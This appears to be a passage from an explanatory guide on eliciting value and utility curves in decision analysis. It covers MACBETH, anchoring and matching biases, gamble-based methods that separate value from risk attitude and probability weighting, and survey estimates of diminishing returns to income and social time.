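*On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) describes a method that needs only qualitative judgements about differences in value, with no numbers. In MACBETH ("Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique"), the person compares two amounts at a time and says whether there is no difference in attractiveness or one that is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. In Morton's example, the buyer calls the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive house "extreme" and the difference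 between the two cheapest "very weak", and can leave other pairs blank.

Software then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of inequalities, to look for scores that fit the person's judgements. Every "strong" difference must be larger than every "moderate" one. The software also flags contradictions and suggests which judgements to change. For example, no scores can fit if the person strongly prefers a to b and b to c, but only weakly prefers a to c.

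Each question is easy to answer, but the verbal answers leave much of the curve's shape undetermined. Suppose a person compares all ten pairs of five amounts of parkland (0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 8 hectares). The person calls the difference between neighbouring amounts "moderate", between amounts two places apart "strong", between amounts three places apart "very strong", and across the full range "extreme". These answers rule out a straight line. On a straight line, going from 5 to 8 hectares would be worth more than going from 0 to 2.5, but the person called the first difference "moderate" and the second "strong". The power curve and the exponential, however, both fit all ten judgements. The software's scores are only one of many sets that fit, and their decimals depend more on the algorithm than on the person's answers.

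### Matching against a second component

The lock-step procedure builds two curves at once by trading one component against another. Suppose the second component is library opening hours, from 0 to 60 a week. The analyst takes the value of the first hectare of parkland as the unit and asks: "City A has 1 hectare of parkland and its libraries never open. City B has no parkland. How many hours a week would City B's libraries have to open to make the two cities equally good?" If the answer is 10, then the first hectare and the first 10 hours are each worth one unit.

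A city with both 1 hectare of parkland and 10 library hours is therefore worth two units. The analyst next asks how much parkland would make a city without library hours equally good, and how many library hours would make a city without parkland equally good. If the answers are 2.3 hectares and 22 hours, each of these amounts is worth two units. The analyst continues in this way to the top of both ranges. Because the two curves share a unit, the analyst can also calculate the weights from them. If all 8 hectares are worth 4.3 units and all 60 hours are worth 3, the weights are about 0.59 for parkland and 0.41 for library hours.

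The method does not ask people to judge the strength of their preferences directly, but it depends on the additive model and requires two answers for every step after the first. As with the difference sequence, any error in an answer carries over into the next question.

| Procedure | Answers needed | What the person compares | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midvalue splitting | 3, plus a check | Two increments with a shared endpoint | The first answer shifts and the others follow |
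| Equal-difference sequence | 1 per step | A new increment with the previous one | Errors accumulate |
| Direct rating | 1 per amount | An increment with the full range | Scores copy the amounts |
| MACBETH | Up to 10 for five amounts | Two amounts, in words | Many curves fit the same words |
| Lock-step matching | 2 per step after the first, for two curves | Two whole situations | The component used for the answer gets too much weight |

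### How a suggested starting point moves the answer

An analyst who proposes a first midvalue can influence the answer through anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and move too little away from it. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of anchoring on midvalue splitting in an online experiment with people from six European countries.

The participants imagined renting a 40-square-metre studio, with rents from €700 to €1,500 a month and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. For rent, the low group saw €860 and then €1,020 as possible midvalues, and the high group saw €1,340 and then €1,180. Two more groups saw one low and one high figure, in opposite orders, and the last group saw none. Those who saw suggestions answered a question about each figure, and then everyone stated their own midvalue. They gave the quarter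 and three-quarter points without any suggestion.

The experiment also measured whether the shift affected the value of a whole flat. The researchers first adjusted the ranges until each participant gave rent and distance equal weight. A flat with the best rent and the worst distance, or the reverse, is then worth 0.5 whatever the shape of the curves. Participants adjusted a third flat, with a rent and a distance inside the ranges, until they judged it as good as those two. Its value should also be 0.5, so any difference from 0.5 comes from the curves.

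The table gives the group averages for the 320 participants in the analysis. Midvalues are on a scale from 0, the lowest rent or shortest distance, to 1, the highest rent or longest distance.

| Suggested starting points | First midvalue, rent | First midvalue, distance | Value of the third flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
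| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The low and high groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for distance, and both differences were statistically significant. The whole curve moved with the first answer. For rent, the area under the curve was 0.45 after low starting points and 0.49 after high ones. For distance, it was 0.43 and 0.45.

The shift of 0.07 is €56 a month on the full rent range and would be 0.56 hectares on the parkland range. That would move the parkland midvalue from about 2.2 to 2.8 hectares and lower the estimate of η on a power curve from 0.46 to 0.34. The shift in hectares is also larger than the gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 hectares between the power curve and the exponential, so a careless suggestion could change the result as much as the choice of formula does.

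The starting point even affected whether the average curve looked bent. In the group without suggestions, the rent midvalue corresponds to about €1,044 on the full range. The first €456 off the highest rent was therefore worth only as much as the remaining €344, so savings had increasing returns, the opposite of the house buyer's curve. After high starting points, the average curve was almost straight.

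The third flat's calculated value was above 0.5 for 51 per cent of the low group and 82 per cent of the high group. But all five averages were significantly above 0.5, including the low group's, which the researchers had expected to be below 0.5. The group given no starting point averaged 0.54, which starting points can't explain. Even without a suggested starting point, participants' judgements about whole flats and about increments seem not to have fitted one additive model exactly.

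### How well the remedies worked

Sun and colleagues conclude that leaving out the starting point is an effective remedy, and so is suggesting both a low and a high one. The evidence for rent is reasonably good. The three remedy groups didn't differ significantly from one another, and their averages all fell between those of the low and high groups. Their differences from the low and high groups were less consistent. The group without suggestions and the low-then-high group differed significantly from the high group, while the high-then-low group differed significantly only from the low group.

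The evidence is weaker for distance. Differences across all five groups narrowly missed statistical significance for the midvalues (p = 0.053) and clearly missed it for the areas (p = 0.123). Both two-sided groups gave significantly lower midvalues than the high group, but the low-then-high group's average of 0.39 was below even the low group's.

High suggestions had most of the effect. Compared with the group that received no suggestion, they raised the average midvalue by 0.06 for rent and 0.04 for distance, while low suggestions lowered it by only 0.01 for each component. The answers from the group without suggestions cannot be taken as the true curve, since people may supply their own starting points. Still, leaving the suggestion out adds no work or questions, so it is the sensible default. An analyst can ask only for the amount that makes the two improvements equal.

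People can misunderstand the task when no analyst is present to catch mistakes as they happen. Of the 440 people recruited, 36 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 84 who gave amounts outside the range or the same amount for all three points. Those 84 were about one in five of the people who finished, even though the researchers had run two pilot studies and included a practice example. The results therefore describe only people who could follow the task.

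### Why the consistency check doesn't reveal the shift

Participants in the experiment also answered the consistency question and could correct their first midvalue, yet the groups still differed. The check only compares a person's answers with each other, and all of those answers follow the same starting point. Points at 0.6, 2.2 and 4.7 hectares would pass, as would points at 1.0, 2.8 and 5.2 hectares, because each set lies on a power curve, though the two curves differ. Passing shows that some smooth curve fits the answers, but the person might have given a different curve after a different first question.

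The check would be more convincing if people already had a fixed curve before they answered. Suppose a person's curve is the parkland exponential, and a low suggestion pulls the first answer from 2.5 down to 2.2 while the later answers are accurate. The person would then give 1.0 and 4.3 as the other two points, and the step from 2.2 to 4.3 would be worth about a fifth more than the step from 1.0 to 2.2. Someone with very firm preferences might notice the difference. But Sun and colleagues, following a large body of psychological research, hold that people partly construct their preferences while answering. If the first answer helps to create the curve, later answers will agree with it.

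To correct for the effect of the starting amount, an analyst who opened with a low amount can run a second session that opens with a high one. The difference between the two midvalues shows how much the procedure itself affects the curve.

In the doctoral dissertation *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun (2026) argues that the problem extends to difference sequences, lock-step matching and direct rating, because each also relies on a number or an order that the analyst supplies. This is plausible, but the 2025 experiment tested only midvalue splitting. For difference sequences, Sun and colleagues expect a small first step to make the later steps too small as well, and they suggest repeating the sequence with a different first step and from the other end. For direct rating, they suggest alternating between high and low amounts.

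### The component used for the answer

Trade-off questions have a related weakness, which affects weights most directly. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) studied it with a second flat-hunting problem in the same online questionnaire. The 336 participants came from the same 440 recruits, so the sample is not independent. The flats differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each participant ranked these three attributes by importance, and 85 per cent put rent first.

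The participants then traded the components off in two ways. In one, they said how large an improvement in their most important component would match the full improvement in each of the others. In the other, they said how large an improvement in each of the others would match the full improvement in their least important component. Consistent answers would give the same weights both ways.

| Component, by the participant's own ranking | Weight when answering in the most important component | Weight when matching the least important component |
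|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

One participant's answers show how the conflict arises. The participant judged the full improvement in commuting distance to be worth 0.42 of the full improvement in rent, and the full improvement in distance to the shops to be worth half of the improvement in commuting distance. Together these answers imply that the improvement in distance to the shops is worth 0.21 of the improvement in rent, but the participant gave 0.25 when asked to compare those two directly.

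Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by anchoring. When a person raises a component from its worst level until the two flats seem equally good, they stop too soon. A small improvement then appears to be enough, so the component looks more valuable than it is. Combining both sets of answers produced weights of 0.581 for the most important component and 0.299 for the middle one, between the two extremes. In a simulation with randomly generated flats, the rankings from the two one-sided methods had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. Their correlations with the combined method's rankings were higher, at 0.81 and 0.87. The combined method requires 17 comparisons for ten components, instead of 9.

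Scale compatibility is an older explanation for the same pattern. It holds that people give extra weight to the component in which they state their answer, because the answer is in that component's units. A tenant who states a rent, for example, thinks more about rent. This also predicts that a small improvement in the adjusted component will seem sufficient, so the 2026 results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

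Delquié proposed a remedy in *‘Bi-matching’* (1997). In ordinary matching, the person fills in one missing amount. In two-way matching, the person adjusts both components of an option at once until it is as good as another option, so neither component alone serves as the answer. In four experiments, which covered both lotteries and riskless options, the resulting trade-offs fell between those found when people adjusted only the more important component and those found when they adjusted only the less important one, though closer to the former. Two-way matching also appeared to reduce random error. People gave the more important component even more weight when they simply chose between options, so two-way matching doesn't establish which weights are right.

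Scale compatibility can distort the shape of a value curve as well as the weights. In the lock-step procedure, the person states how much parkland would make up for losing 10 library hours. If parkland gets extra weight because the answer is in hectares, the stated amount will be too small. A person whose true answer is 2.3 hectares might say 2.0, and since the unit was 1 hectare, parkland would show no diminishing returns over that range. Midvalue splitting should reduce this problem, because both improvements are in hectares and any extra weight applies equally to each. This is a good reason to prefer a midvalue question without a starting point for measuring the shape of a single curve, and to keep matching for the weights.

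## Asking with gambles, and separating value from attitude to risk

In most of the procedures above, people judge whether one improvement is as large as another, and some economists distrust such judgements. When the questions are about gambles, people choose between options instead. Suppose a person's free time could be anything from 0 to 8 hours a day, and a new job would give them an equal chance of 0 or 8 hours. The analyst asks how many hours for certain would be exactly as good as taking the job. The answer is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

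If 0 hours has a utility of 0 and 8 hours has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so its certainty equivalent has a utility of 0.5. Repeating the question with gambles between the certainty equivalent and each end of the range gives the points at 0.25 and 0.75. The curve through these points is the person's utility under risk.

To find a probability equivalent, the analyst instead fixes the certain amount, say 2 hours, and asks what chance of 8 hours, with no free time otherwise, would be just as good. If the answer is 57 per cent, 2 hours has a utility of 0.57. Abbas calls this number a "preference probability" and explains why it helps with risky decisions. An analyst can replace every possible result of an option with an equally good chance of the best result, then add up the chances. This gives each option a single probability of the best result, and the person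 should choose the option with the highest probability.

### Why a concave utility need not mean diminishing returns

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so this person is risk averse by the usual definition. But if the person also judges that going from no oranges to three is as large an improvement as going from three to eight, then three oranges are the midvalue point, and diminishing returns fully explain the indifference. Dyer and Sarin call this person "relatively risk neutral", because risk does not affect their preferences once the value of the oranges is accounted for.

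To separate the two influences, they write utility as a function of value:

u(x) = f(v(x))

Here v is the value curve and f describes the person's attitude to risk in value. If f is straight, the person is relatively risk neutral. If f is concave, the person is relatively risk averse, and the certainty equivalent of an even gamble lies below the midvalue point. If f is convex, the person is relatively risk prone, and the certainty equivalent lies above it.

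Suppose the value of free time follows a square root, v = √(x/8), and the person is also averse to risk in value, with f(v) = v^0.8. Then u = (x/8)^0.4. The certainty equivalent of the even gamble between 0 and 8 hours solves

(x/8)^0.4 = 0.5

so x = 8 × 0.5^2.5, or about 1.4 hours. The midvalue point is 2 hours. The gamble gives 4 hours on average, so the person gives up about 2.6 hours for certainty, of which 2 hours are due to diminishing returns and 0.6 to attitude to risk. An analyst who mistakes 1.4 hours for the midvalue point gets an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and a curvature η of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

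The general relation follows from differentiating u twice:

η of utility = η of value + x v′(x) a(v), where a(v) = −f″(v) / f′(v)

In the example, the added term is 0.1 at every amount. The table shows that it can be large or negative for other people facing the same gamble.

| Value curve | Attitude to risk in value | Midvalue point | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x/8) | Neutral, f = v | 2 hours | 2 hours |
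| √(x/8) | Averse, f = v^0.8 | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| √(x/8) | Prone, f = v² | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| x/8 | Averse, f = √v | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The people in the top and bottom rows give the same answer to every gamble, although only one of them has diminishing returns. The person with f = v² also has diminishing returns but values every gamble at its average payoff, so their utility is a straight line.

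How much the mistake matters depends on the person. In the earlier division of 100 units between friendship and leisure, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, an η of 0.6 gives a split of 66 to 34, close to the correct 69 to 31. For the person in the bottom row, using the gamble answers would also give a split of 69 to 31, but the best split gives everything to friendship.

### Whether risk should count separately

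The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person's preferences among gambles should depend only on how strongly they prefer the outcomes. If so, f is straight and gamble questions measure value directly. The decision theorists Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected his argument because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk.

Dyer and Sarin cite a condition that Harsanyi's view requires. If a coin toss decides how much free time a person gets, the way they rank improvements to the heads outcome must not depend on the tails outcome. The standard axioms of expected utility don't guarantee this, so a person can satisfy those axioms and still have a curved f.

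David Bell and Howard Raiffa took a position between these. They allowed f to be curved but argued that a rational person's aversion to risk in value should be the same at every level of value, which makes f a straight line or an exponential. The function v^0.8 breaks their rule because its a(v), 0.2/v, falls as value rises. Since their rule still allows an exponential f, we still can't work out the value curve from answers about gambles alone.

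### How people weight probabilities

All of this assumes that people treat a 50 per cent chance as exactly half. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, drops that assumption. For a gamble that gives x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, the theory gives the value

w(p) U(x) + (1 − w(p)) U(y)

where w(p) is the weight the person gives to the probability p. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, summarise earlier measurements in which the average weight for a chance of one third is about one third, but the average weight for a chance of two thirds is only about 0.51.

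Suppose someone's U is √(x/8), with no further aversion to risk in value. For a one-third chance of 8 hours and nothing otherwise, their certainty equivalent is 0.89 hours, which gives the correct exponent of 0.5. For a two-thirds chance, it is 2.1 hours. An analyst who uses the stated probability without adjusting for how the person weights it assigns 2.1 hours a utility of 0.67 and gets an exponent of 0.30. The same person therefore seems to have an η of 0.5 in one question and 0.7 in the other.

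Probability equivalents have the same fault. Two hours is worth half of the full range to this person, but they would ask for a chance of almost two thirds before giving up two certain hours, because they give a weight of one half only to a chance that large.

Probability weighting can also produce the same answer as the risk aversion in the first example. If a person gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, and U is the square root of hours, the certainty equivalent is 8 × 0.42², which is again 1.4 hours. A single answer can't show whether the missing 0.6 hours come from a curved f or an underweighted probability.

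### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to ask about gambles without needing to know how people weight the probabilities. The analyst chooses two small amounts, r and a slightly larger R, and a starting amount t₀ above both. The person then compares two gambles:

- a chance p of t₀, and R otherwise
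- a chance p of t₁, and r otherwise

The analyst adjusts t₁ until the gambles are equally good. The gain from t₀ to t₁ then makes up for getting r instead of R. Under prospect theory, the indifference means that

w(p) U(t₁) + (1 − w(p)) U(r) = w(p) U(t₀) + (1 − w(p)) U(R)

and, after rearranging,

U(t₁) − U(t₀) = [(1 − w(p)) / w(p)] × [U(R) − U(r)]

Next, t₁ takes the place of t₀, and the person states a new amount t₂. Since p, r and R are the same as before, the right-hand side is the same too. Therefore

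U(t₂) − U(t₁) = U(t₁) − U(t₀)

The unknown weight has cancelled. It affects how far apart the amounts are, but every step has the same utility.

Suppose the good is free time, with p = 0.5, r = 0, R = 15 minutes and t₀ = 1 hour. If a person's U is the square root function and they weight the chance at 0.5, they answer 2.25 hours and then 4 hours. A second person with the same U who weights the chance at 0.42 answers 2.9 and then 5.7 hours. For each person, the square roots of t₀ and the two answers rise in equal steps (1, 1.5 and 2 for the first, 1, 1.69 and 2.38 for the second), so the analyst recovers an exponent of 0.5 from both.

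The trade-off method cancels only probability weighting. If U itself includes an aversion to risk in value, the method measures that too. For the person with u = (x/8)^0.4 and a weight of 0.5, the answers would be 3.1 and 6.8 hours, which give an exponent of 0.4. Experiments are needed to test whether the curve from this method is also the value curve.

The method also has practical drawbacks. It usually takes a few more questions, as Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge, and each question involves two gambles. The curve starts at t₀, so it leaves out the lowest amounts, where a square root is steepest.

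Errors also carry forward, as they do in a sequence of equal steps without gambles. Suppose the person whose correct answers are 2.25, 4 and 6.25 hours first answers 2.5 and then answers accurately. The next two answers will be 4.3 and 6.7 hours. The last gap should be 1.8 times as wide as the first but is only about 1.6 times, so the curve looks straighter than it is.

### Experiments that measured both curves

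Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether the two curves coincide for money. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The other 47 began with the trade-off method, using a one-in-three chance, an R of 2,000 francs, an r of 1,000 francs and a t₀ of 5,000 francs (about $830). After six steps, they had reached an average of 26,810 francs. The students also compared improvements directly, without gambles, in a sequence of equal steps that began with the step from t₀ to t₁.

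| Step | Trade-off method, average francs | Direct comparison, average francs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the trade-off method) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211), while both curves bent significantly away from a straight line.

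The agreement might only mean that students handled two similar tasks in the same way. To check, the researchers asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents, a task that looks quite different. The answers for one-in-three chances agreed with the other two curves, but those for two-in-three chances did not when the analysis took the probability at face value. The average certainty equivalent was 13,329 francs for a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the student's own top amount and 5,000 francs otherwise. If the probability is taken at face value, the average should have been close to the fourth trade-off step, about 18,000 francs. When the analysis used a weight of 0.51 instead of two thirds, the difference was no longer significant and all four curves agreed.

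The researchers fitted a power curve to each student's answers. The median exponents corresponded to an η of 0.23 for the trade-off method, 0.36 for direct comparison and 0.12 for the one-third gambles. For the two-thirds gambles, η was 1.33 when probabilities were taken at face value and 0.23 after the correction. That change is far larger than any difference between the other methods.

This is good evidence that uncorrected certainty equivalents exaggerate diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for a single underlying curve. The exponents varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 0.70 for the trade-off method and 2.04 for direct comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 like the one in the free-time example. Analyses of individual students gave no significant results. The money was hypothetical, and the correction applied the same average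 weights from earlier studies to every student. The direct comparisons also gave higher amounts at all five later steps. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the two amounts that anchored every comparison, which would shift the later amounts but hardly change the shape of the curve.

For health, *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities* (Stalmeier and Bezembinder, 1999) compared gambles with direct judgements of differences, using the share of time a person suffers from migraine. The curves from eight participants still differed clearly after the correction for probabilities. The researchers then suspected that people saw the same outcomes as gains in one kind of question and losses in the other. When both kinds of question used the same framing, the curves from seven participants were identical. Seven people are too few to establish that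 the curves are generally the same, but the result gives a second reason why answers to gambles can go wrong. A person who thinks of a guaranteed amount as already theirs may see the bad outcome of a gamble as a loss, and people tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size.

The largest of these comparisons supports separate curves for value and for utility under risk. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both curves in 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, in two consecutive years. The results clearly rejected a straight-line relation between utility and value and favoured an exponential one, as Bell and Raiffa had recommended. Most of the farmers were risk seeking relative to their value curves, so their utility under risk would understate how quickly value diminishes. The French students' uncorrected answers had overstated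 it.

The two positions are closer than they look. Dyer and Sarin put everything that value doesn't explain into f, while Abdellaoui and colleagues put it into the weights for probabilities. If an analyst calculates utility by taking probabilities at face value, weighting alone can curve the relation between utility and value, so a curve found this way doesn't prove that people have an attitude to risk in value itself. The evidence from 47 students and a handful of people judging migraine doesn't show that this attitude is absent either. A single curve is a reasonable hypothesis for group averages once the analysis corrects for weighting and framing, but an analyst shouldn't assume it for one person.

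### Which kind of question to use

Riskless questions are the better way to measure the shape of a value curve, whether or not value is distinct from attitude to risk. If the two are distinct, only riskless questions measure value. If there is only one curve, riskless questions still measure it without any correction for probabilities. This applies to decisions such as dividing a week between friends and leisure, where the person knows roughly how much of each they will get.

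When the outcomes of a decision are uncertain, the person also needs f, a utility function over total value. In one method that Abbas covers, the analyst first builds the value function for whole situations and then applies a single utility function to it. The analyst measures the value curves with questions that involve no risk, and uses gambles only to measure the person's attitude to risk in total value.

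Dyer and Sarin suggest a shortcut for components that are awkward to gamble on. A car buyer may find it easy to answer gamble questions about cost but not about appearance. The analyst can measure both utility and value for cost, work out the buyer's attitude to risk in value, put the two components on a common scale, and apply that attitude to the value curve for appearance. This relies on their conjecture that a person has the same relative risk attitude for every component. Wakker and Deneffe's findings are compatible with the conjecture. People were more averse to risk when the gambles concerned length of life than when they concerned money, but the trade-off method gave similar curvature for both. The correlation between an individual farmer's measured attitudes in the two years was low, which suggests caution about reusing old answers.

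Some people can't make sense of comparing improvements but can choose between gambles. For them, the trade-off method is the best substitute, and the analyst should record the result as utility under risk. If there is time to ask for only one certainty equivalent, a gamble with a one-in-three chance is better than one with an even chance, because people on average weight a one-in-three chance at close to its stated probability.

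## Estimating curves for income, health, company and free time from population surveys

Questions about gambles and increments reveal one person's curve at a time, but surveys can estimate a curve for a whole population in two main ways. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and how much of a good they have, then work out how the two are related. Or they can ask people to choose between described lives or policies. With the first method, nobody has to judge an amount they have never had, but the curve comes mostly from comparing people who may differ in many other ways.

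### Reading η from life satisfaction

For income, the usual equation is

h = α (y^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + e

Here h is reported well-being, y is income, and z₁, z₂ and so on are other circumstances such as age, marital status and employment. The term e covers everything the survey didn't record. The first term again comes from the power family, so α gives the strength of income's effect and η gives its curvature.

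Suppose people who are otherwise alike report an average satisfaction of 6.0 on $20,000 a year, 6.4 on $40,000 and 6.8 on $80,000. Each doubling adds 0.4 points, so η is 1. If the second doubling added only 0.3 points, the ratio of the two gains would be 0.75. On a power curve this ratio equals 2^(1−η), so η would be about 1.4. Real answers are much noisier, so researchers use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the η that makes the observed answers most probable.

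Layard and colleagues applied it to six surveys, after converting all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Survey | Responses | η | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 17,603 | 1.20 | 0.91–1.48 |
| World Values Survey (50 countries) | 37,288 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.45 |
| European Social Survey | 26,687 | 1.34 | 1.12–1.55 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 8,175 | 1.19 | 0.87–1.52 |
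| German Socio-Economic Panel | 78,877 | 1.26 | 0.90–1.63 |
| British Household Panel Survey | 43,484 | 1.30 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Combined | 212,114 | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

With η = 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about 42 per cent as much after income doubles, and about 18 times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $100,000. Four of the six surveys have intervals that include 1, so each of those surveys is compatible with a logarithmic curve. The intervals for the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey are entirely above 1, as is the combined interval.

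The six estimates are close, but they share a method, so any fault in it would affect them all. Layard and colleagues included only people aged 30 to 55. They also dropped the 5 per cent whose incomes were furthest above the level predicted from their circumstances and the 5 per cent furthest below it, because many of those incomes were probably misreported or temporary. In their plots, those incomes had no clear relationship with happiness. The estimate therefore applies to fairly ordinary incomes in middle age and should not be extended to destitution or great wealth.

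In a 2025 article, Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, gives a dollar a weight of 5 for a household with about $14,000 a year and 0.2 for one with about $140,000. These incomes are after taxes and benefits and are adjusted for household size. A 25-fold fall in weight over a tenfold rise in income implies an η of 1.4. Equitable Growth holds the weights constant below the lower income and above the higher one, because researchers know little about marginal value there. About 85 per cent of American households fall between the two.

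Estimates from behaviour vary much more. Havranek (2013) examined 2,735 estimates of how far people shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change, a quantity that equals 1/η in the standard model. Researchers had reported negative and insignificant results too rarely, which raised the average by about 0.5. After correction, the average for people who hold assets was 0.3 to 0.4, so η would be between 2.5 and 3.3. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion: A Meta-Analysis*, collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separated it from willingness to shift spending over time. They also found publication bias, and an earlier version of their paper gives a corrected average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Risk aversion describes utility under risk, so these figures don't establish the curvature of value, but they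 do show that estimates agree little when they depend on a model of saving or investment.

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that every way of estimating the marginal value of income depends on strong assumptions, which researchers don't always recognise. For the satisfaction surveys, one assumption is that each point on the answer scale represents the same amount of happiness.

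### Whether the answer scale is straight

The economist Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2005 that diminishing returns in reported happiness may come from the way people report it. If the step from 8 to 9 represents more felt happiness than the step from 3 to 4, reported happiness will flatten as income rises even if felt happiness doesn't. Layard and colleagues describe a similar effect in an experiment where people rated the length of noises. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings flattened as the noises got longer, but on a scale without an upper limit they were roughly proportional to the true length.

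The mathematics is the same as for attitude to risk. If felt happiness is a curved function of reported happiness, then

η of felt happiness = η of reported happiness − c × s

Here s is how many points reported happiness rises when the logarithm of income rises by 1, and c is the proportional rate at which the felt happiness per point grows as one moves up the scale. If c is constant, each point represents e^c times as much felt happiness as the one below it.

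In the six surveys, s was between 0.35 and 0.81 at average incomes. With s = 0.6, c would have to be 2.1 for felt happiness to rise in a straight line with income. Each point on the scale would then represent about eight times as much happiness as the point below, which is hard to believe. Reducing η from 1.26 to 1 would require each point to represent only about one and a half times as much happiness as the point below.

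Layard and colleagues estimated c from the German panel, which interviews the same people every year. After they removed the effects of changing circumstances and of lasting differences between people, the random variation left in each person's answers was smaller for people who reported more happiness. If felt happiness varies equally at every level, a point near the top of the scale must represent more felt happiness than a point lower down. On that assumption, they estimated c at 0.153, which makes each point in the middle of the scale worth about 17 per cent more than the one below.

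They calculate that this lowers η by only 0.02, to 1.24. That reduction looks too small, because the formula for their last step omits α, which makes the result depend on the currency unit. Multiplying 0.153 by the German values of s (0.55 between people and 0.36 for the same person over time) gives a reduction of 0.06 to 0.08 and an η of about 1.2. Another of their tests, which compares the happier and less happy halves of the sample, gives a reduction of 0.09 for Germany but only 0.01 for all the surveys combined. A third test, which treats the answers as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them, gives an η of 1.23. The scale seems to bend, but not enough to account for the diminishing returns to income.

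The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make a more general form of the objection, based on how widely the answers are spread. Suppose half of a poorer group answer 4 and the other half 8, while everyone in a richer group answers 7. The richer group has the higher average, 7 against 6. But if each point is worth twice the one below, so that an answer of h stands for 2^h units of happiness, the poorer group averages 136 units and the richer group 128. Ruling this out requires evidence of how much each point is worth, not just a ranking of answers. If each point is worth only 17 per cent more than the one below, the richer group stays ahead. But that evidence depends on the assumption about random variation. If happy people's feelings are simply steadier, nothing about the scale can be inferred from the German figures.

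### Income and the unhappiest fifth

The curve for income can differ depending on whether a survey asks "How good is your life?" or "How did you feel yesterday?", and researchers have long disputed its shape at high incomes. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes an analysis of American survey data that found no improvement in daily emotional well-being above about $75,000 a year, although people's evaluations of their lives kept rising. A later study, which recorded people's feelings during the day, found no such plateau. Other researchers found no relationship between income and daily happiness in American time-use data.

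Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers tried in 2023 to reconcile the first two results. According to Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, they concluded that happiness rises with the logarithm of income on average, but flattens above $100,000 among the unhappiest 20 per cent. This means that η is 1 for the average, while the unhappiest group has something close to a ceiling.

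Arslan objects that they never estimated the threshold. They took the $100,000 figure from the earlier study, split the data there and compared the slopes on either side. This method doesn't require the two lines to meet, so happiness can jump at the threshold. It does jump among the unhappiest 15 per cent, which doesn't fit well with the idea that money stops helping at that point.

Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, question whether the result describes unhappy people. One person might have a happiness score of 3 on $100,000 and 6 on $200,000, while another goes from 6 to 3. The lowest score is 3 at both incomes, so the line through the lowest scores is flat, even though the extra money doubled the first person's score. To conclude that money doesn't help unhappy people, one has to assume that income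 causes the differences in happiness and that people keep roughly the same happiness rank as their incomes change. The flattening describes groups, so it shouldn't be used as the curve of an individual unhappy person.

### Company

*The declining marginal utility of social time for subjective well-being* (Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues, 2018) used Gallup World Poll data from 243,075 people in 166 countries to test whether happiness keeps rising with time spent in company, as psychologists had largely assumed. Respondents reported how many hours they had spent with family and friends the day before and rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers fitted a piecewise linear curve, using an algorithm to choose the points where the slope changes.

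The algorithm placed one joint, at five hours. Each extra hour up to that point was associated with a rise of 0.11 on the ladder, and further hours with no rise. For a score based on ten yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had laughed or felt respected, the joint was at three hours. About 44 per cent of respondents were above five hours, and 68 per cent were above three.

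Fitting straight segments to any smooth curve produces a joint, so a joint alone doesn't prove there is a ceiling. The slope beyond it is more informative. If the ladder score followed the logarithm of hours, the slope at ten hours would be a quarter of the slope at two and a half, or about 0.03 points an hour. The estimated slope above five hours was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.001, so the score flattens much more sharply than a logarithm would.

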